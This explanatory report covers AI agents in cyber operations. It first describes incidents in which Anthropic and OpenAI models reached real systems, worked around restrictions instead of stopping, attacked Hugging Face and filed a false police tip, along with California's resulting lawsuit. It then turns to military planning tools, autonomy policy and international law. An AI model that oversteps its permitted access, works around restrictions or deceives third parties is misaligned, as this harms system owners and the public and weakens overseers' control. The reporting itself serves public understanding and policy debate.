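北京商报 reports that in July and August Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three similar cases, in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected companies didn't know until Anthropic told them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that these models did not technically escape, because they had been given internet access by mistake. The cases are therefore less alarming as evidence of what the models would do to get out, but the models still had no authority to use other people's systems.

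On 9 October Anthropic published a broader report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which said that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as OpenAI's agents had. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

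Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The harm was tiny compared with the attack on Hugging Face, but a 35-second halt would have been even less useful, because sending a form takes a single action and afterwards there is nothing left to stop. Anthropic would have had to block the submission beforehand or require a person to approve it. Anthropic was also slower to tell the people affected than OpenAI, which notified Hugging Face nine days after the agents entered its production systems.

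### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on people's decision to test models they knew to be dangerous, in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It doesn't allege that anyone ordered the attack, but it calls the result "entirely foreseeable".

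The state argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and are therefore a public nuisance under Californian law. It also accuses the company of breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly because OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change those practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties.

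According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all these incidents. That makes it hard to tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were minor.

OpenAI has publicly argued that California singled it out. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the problem had been "identified by every major AI lab" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also told Boone that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Anthropic's cases support the claim that other labs have the problem too. But the argument could also help California, because it is harder to argue that a risk was unforeseeable if every major lab had identified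 it.

The two sides also describe the discovery differently. The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's technical report says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it approached Hugging Face the next day about the credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already changed two of them after the break-in, which helped the companies realise they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's version reflects better on its monitoring, but the alert came six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion.

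OpenAI's report contains evidence for both sides on whether the attack was foreseeable. The company attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, which would count against foreseeability. The state can point to the decision on 27 June to let the run continue, and to the finding that OpenAI's ordinary product instructions and software could have made such behaviour much rarer.

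No court has yet tested these arguments. The latest public development was Bonta's explanation of why he had sued, which The News International reported on 23 November in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case was then a week old and still at the complaint stage.

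## Military cyber planning tools and the law on delegated operations

Armed forces also break into other people's systems, but deliberately and with a government's authority. Before approving a cyber operation, a commander has to judge whether it will have the intended effect, how it might harm civilians, and whether the other side will discover it or escalate the conflict in response.

A cyber operation can succeed in one respect and fail in another. *Twilight of the human hacker*, a 2020 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, gives the example of Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges in a highly protected plant, but it also spread across the internet. Security researchers found it in 2010, which exposed the American role.

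Software can help with some of these judgements more than others.

| Judgement | What a planning tool can use | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Results of past missions and data on the target's network | Whether the effect would help the wider campaign |
| Harm to civilians | A map of the systems connected to the target | Connections that nobody has mapped |
| Discovery | How often opponents noticed similar operations | Cases where they noticed and kept quiet |
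| Escalation | Very few past cases | How another government will interpret the attack |

Escalation is the hardest to estimate because a tool that learns from experience has little to learn from. In 2020, cyber conflict between states still consisted of skirmishes that governments tried to deny.

### From Plan X to Project IKE

The best-documented American planning tool is Project IKE, which began in 2012 as a DARPA programme called Plan X. Until then, according to the Center for Public Integrity, military hackers drew their plans on whiteboards and reported progress on handwritten slips of paper. Almost every unit had a story about a tired colleague erasing a plan by leaning on the whiteboard. DARPA objected that cyberspace "operates at machine speed, not human speed".

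The developers first tried hand gestures and holographic displays, then turned to software that could run several existing programs in quick succession. In 2015 Edward Cardon, the general who led the Army's cyber forces, urged DARPA to build a more ambitious system that would coordinate all cyber operations and help decide which attacks might work and when to use them.

Plan X gave commanders a common operating picture, or shared view of the situation. The U.S. Army's *Plan-X harnesses collaboration, innovation to build mission command system for cyberspace* explains that Plan X used the standard icons officers already knew from battlefield planning. Commanders could also coordinate cyber operations with artillery, intelligence and electronic warfare, according to the U.S. Army's *X Marks the Spot*. At a demonstration in September 2018, two screens showed who belonged to each cyber team,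 who reported to whom and what was happening on the network. A user could click on a hacker to see that person's skills and past missions. The demonstration used invented data because the real details were secret.

DARPA's programme manager, Frank Pound, planned to hand Plan X to the Defense Department and Cyber Command in October 2017, according to DVIDS's *DARPA’s Plan X Uses New Technologies to ‘See’ Cyber Effects*. Instead, the Strategic Capabilities Office, which turns promising technology into usable military tools, took it over in December 2018 and renamed it Project IKE. The Air Force Research Laboratory then gave the main developer, Two Six Labs, a $95 million contract. By 2020, US Cyber Command was receiving a new version every three weeks.

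It is unclear how much Cyber Command relied on IKE. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the military began using IKE in 2018 and that its output filled two of the three giant screens in Fort Meade's operations centre on most days. But in C4ISRNET's *Cyber warriors lack planning tools. That could change* (2019), a Defense Department spokesman still described work towards "eventual operational use". Both accounts could be accurate if Cyber Command was trying out unfinished versions on real work.

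### Two numbers for each plan

IKE was meant to let commanders give decision makers one number for an operation's chance of success and another for its risk of collateral damage, such as destroying a civilian network connected to the target. It would also recommend courses of action for defensive operations, according to the president of Two Six Labs in *Air Force takes ownership of DARPA cyber warfare program* (Sirota, 2019). How IKE produces these numbers and recommendations is secret.

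An invented example shows how much two such numbers can help a commander who wants to cut an enemy headquarters off from its supply system for a day.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 70% |
| Chance of disrupting a civilian network | 5% | 0.5% |

Let V be the value of success and H the harm from disrupting the civilian network. Plan A is better when its extra chance of success is worth more than its extra risk:

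0.20 × V > 0.045 × H

That is true when H is less than about 4.4 times V. Plan A might be reasonable if the civilian network runs a shop's website, but not if it runs a hospital. The commander needs to know which it is, and the 5% figure alone doesn't show this. Someone also has to decide how much a day's disruption is worth. Neither number covers discovery or escalation.

Cardon valued the numbers because his own proposals had contained so much guesswork. When he had to describe the uncertainty, his superiors often refused permission. He said IKE categorised risk in a way that gave him "a pretty good level of confidence". Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor, warned that people are tempted to treat a number as rigorous because it came from a computer.

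That confidence is hard to check against a small number of past operations. Suppose the tool predicts a 90% chance of success for each of ten missions, but the true chance is 70%. There is still about a 15% chance that at least nine would succeed, making the tool look accurate. Estimates of rare harm are even harder to test. If the tool puts the risk to civilians at 1% per operation and the true risk is 3%, there is a 22% chance that fifty operations in a row will do no harm.

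Mayhem, the machine that won DARPA's 2016 contest, contributed a lot to the Pentagon's enthusiasm for automation. Most spectators did not know that Mayhem had stopped producing attacks and repairs partway through the contest. Its team asked to restart it and the other competitors refused, but it recovered.

As of 2020, people made the decisions, with advice from IKE. The Center for Public Integrity reports that commanders might eventually let an operation proceed without further human intervention if its odds of success were high, which was technically feasible but not yet in use. A high chance of success would be a poor reason on its own, since an operation can achieve its aim and still have unintended effects, as Stuxnet did when it spread beyond its target.

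### What the military has published since

IKE's details became classified once the programme left DARPA, and little else about it is public beyond budget figures. The Pentagon planned to spend $27 million on it in 2020 and requested $30.6 million for 2021.

In the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, Army Cyber Command presents a newer tool, GHOSTCREW, which simulates likely attack paths and recommends actions to red teams, the people who play the attacker in tests. It is meant to give junior operators the benefit of veterans' experience, but they may also be the least able to recognise bad advice, as the experiment with radiologists suggested. Another set of tools found an enemy's hidden control servers in minutes, where traditional analysis would have taken days. The Army gives no error rates for either.

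On 16 September 2026, witnesses warned members of the US Congress that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were discussing military targeting broadly, but a commander with two numbers and thirty seconds to judge a cyber planning tool's recommendation would have the same problem. Automation bias would make the commander even less likely to refuse.

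### When the agent loses contact

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reports on a NATO workshop held in Prague in October 2017. Besides the usual argument for autonomy, which is speed, it points out that vehicles, soldiers' equipment and missiles lose their connections, sometimes because an enemy forces them to. When that happens, there may be nobody who can approve an action.

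If a vehicle's radio is jammed when malware begins interfering with its controls, an agent that needs permission from headquarters can only wait. This loss of contact is a stronger argument for letting the agent act alone than the need for speed, because faster approval would not help.

The same platforms are poorly suited to running a sophisticated agent, though, because they have limited power, space and computing capacity. An agent that relies on distant computers or a swarm of other agents would be badly impaired when it had to work alone. Kott and colleagues therefore leave open whether autonomous agents are worth the extra training and certification in places with unreliable connections.

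They also set limits where an agent's mistakes could kill. One option is for people to keep the final say over any decision with lethal consequences. A crew on board the vehicle can do this, but a person at headquarters cannot if the link is broken. The other option is to physically separate the weapons from the systems the agent can reach, so that even a rogue agent could not fire them. This still works when the vehicle is out of contact.

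For systems whose failure would have severe consequences, Kott and colleagues suggest proving mathematically what the agent can do, testing it exhaustively, or running several agents that vote on each action. If three agents each make the wrong choice 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Agents trained in the same simulator are unlikely to err independently, so the real benefit would be smaller.

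After a mission, it may be hard to find out what an agent did. Kott and colleagues point out that equipment in the field has little storage and may delete useful training data before it returns. For the same reason, it could lose the evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

### Who may approve an American operation

President Obama's classified Presidential Policy Directive 20 required several steps, including high-level White House meetings, before Cyber Command could attack. Officers complained that approval was almost impossible to get because the results were uncertain.

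President Trump replaced that order in 2018. The new one is also classified, but people familiar with it told the Center for Public Integrity that, after coordinating with intelligence officials, the secretary of defense can approve certain types of operation without asking anyone higher. The government has not disclosed which types qualify or whether one approval can cover a series of targets that software chooses later. The second question is the most important one for an autonomous agent.

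The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates to November 2012. It governs weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, such as a drone that chooses which radar to destroy. The current text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so the directive does not cover an agent that chooses which server to disable.

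DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted that exclusion in the last update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to issue a further revision and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December.

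The memorandum does not call for the exclusion to end. Cyber agents might instead come under its classified annex or a separate policy it orders on the use of AI in national security systems. The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could meet that definition without approving actions in advance. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties and privacy, but it has no equivalent passage on harm to civilians abroad.

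Others want the revision to settle what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions, because people use the existing terms interchangeably for systems with very different levels of human control. Either change could help with cyber agents, but only if the department also dropped or narrowed the exclusion.

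AI companies are losing some of their power to limit how the military uses their models. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The June memorandum adds that no company may be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Under these terms, the limits on military use depend largely on what the law forbids.

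### When an agent's act becomes a state's act

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. An agent has no legal standing, so lawyers can treat it as a tool of whoever deploys it. If an army unit releases an agent and it disables a hospital that nobody chose as a target, the state is still responsible.

The acts of private groups are harder to attribute to a state. They count as the state's if it instructed, directed or controlled the group. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in 1986, when it ruled that the United States was not responsible for abuses by rebels it had armed and trained in Nicaragua, because it lacked "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A state that gives a criminal group a trained cyber agent supplies both equipment and part of the judgement about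 whom to attack and how. Existing cases do not settle whether that would amount to control.

Investigators also have to establish who ordered an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens through a misconfigured database. Such tokens can let one person's program pass as another's, so tracing an attack to an agent's account would be weak evidence.

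Attribution matters most when an agent responds to an attack. International law sometimes allows a state to respond to an unlawful act with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. They must be proportionate and aim to make the responsible state stop. A state that takes them against the wrong country breaks the law, even if the mistake is honest. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, written at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia, is about automated responses of this kind. Such responses risk targeting the wrong country, because an intruder can route an attack through a third country's computers within seconds, while identifying the attacker may take months.

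### When software chooses the target

During an armed conflict, the law of war adds rules on whom a force may attack. The fullest version of these rules is in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic principles of distinction and proportionality.

**Distinction** means that a force may attack only military objectives. A server can qualify if it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it would give a definite advantage. An agent cannot easily judge this from network data alone, because a military supply system and a hospital's records may run on the same commercial computers. Even when no AI is involved, states disagree about whether disabling a system without physical damage is an "attack", and whether civilian data have the same protection as civilian buildings.

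**Proportionality** forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. IKE's estimate of collateral risk could inform this judgement, but the law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. In the earlier example, the commander would also need to know how much harm the 5% case could cause. A small chance of shutting down a regional hospital could be excessive even if a much larger chance of interrupting a website would not be.

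Delegation puts the most strain on the duty to take **precautions**. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong.

A planner normally checks a particular target before the attack. If an agent will select the target later, the planner has to check the limits on its choice instead. For the supply system, these might be a list of permitted networks, a ban on any server shared with a civilian service, and an expiry time. The agent also needs conditions for stopping if it loses contact, since headquarters could no longer cancel the attack. A commander who cannot predict what the agent will do within those limits has a weak basis for claiming to have taken feasible precautions.

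### Does existing law suffice?

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) is the main collection on these questions. It covers what autonomy means, how autonomous cyber defence operates and how the law applies to it. The book comes from the CCDCOE, whose publications do not represent NATO's official position.

One view is that existing law is sufficient because it binds states and the people who plan attacks, whatever tools they use. On this view, nobody has to teach an agent what proportionality means, and the law already forbids using an agent whose behaviour is too unpredictable for a commander to judge the likely harm. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* starts from the similar position that Australia is investing in such capabilities and must use them consistently with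 the law.

Sceptics doubt that states could comply in practice. An agent trained in a simulator may be unreliable on a hostile network and unable to explain its choices, so a lawyer reviewing it beforehand would have little evidence to assess. Individuals can also escape criminal responsibility even when the state remains responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and it may be impossible to prove that anyone intended to attack a hospital that an agent selected as a target.

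No common standard of human control fills the gap. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, sets out several. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control" in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A human on the loop might meet the British standard but not that of the 42 states. The UN has also discussed cyber operations and autonomous weapons in separate forums, much as American policy separates them.

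The first view is convincing about what the law prohibits but less reassuring about enforcement. To show that a commander had been reckless, an outsider would need the agent's logs, the limits set on it and the approval record, and the attacking state would hold all three. More precise duties to test agents and keep records would help without changing the basic rules.

Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, see a wider governance gap in Europe. They recommend that the EU develop a strategy for monitoring autonomous agents in real time, invest in AI defences, and depend less on American frontier models. They think Europe has years rather than decades to adapt, although in July they found that the best systems still struggled with long-term planning and recovering from errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs on Zero Energy suggest that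 those weaknesses already offer less protection.

Monitoring is the proposal most relevant to the legal problem, because better records of what agents do would help investigators establish who was responsible. It would also require deciding who may watch whose networks. The other two proposals concern Europe's ability to defend itself. The export order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June strengthens the case for less dependence on foreign AI. The White House does not want American forces to rely on AI that a company can switch off. European governments share that concern, and they also have to consider that a foreign government might cut off their access.
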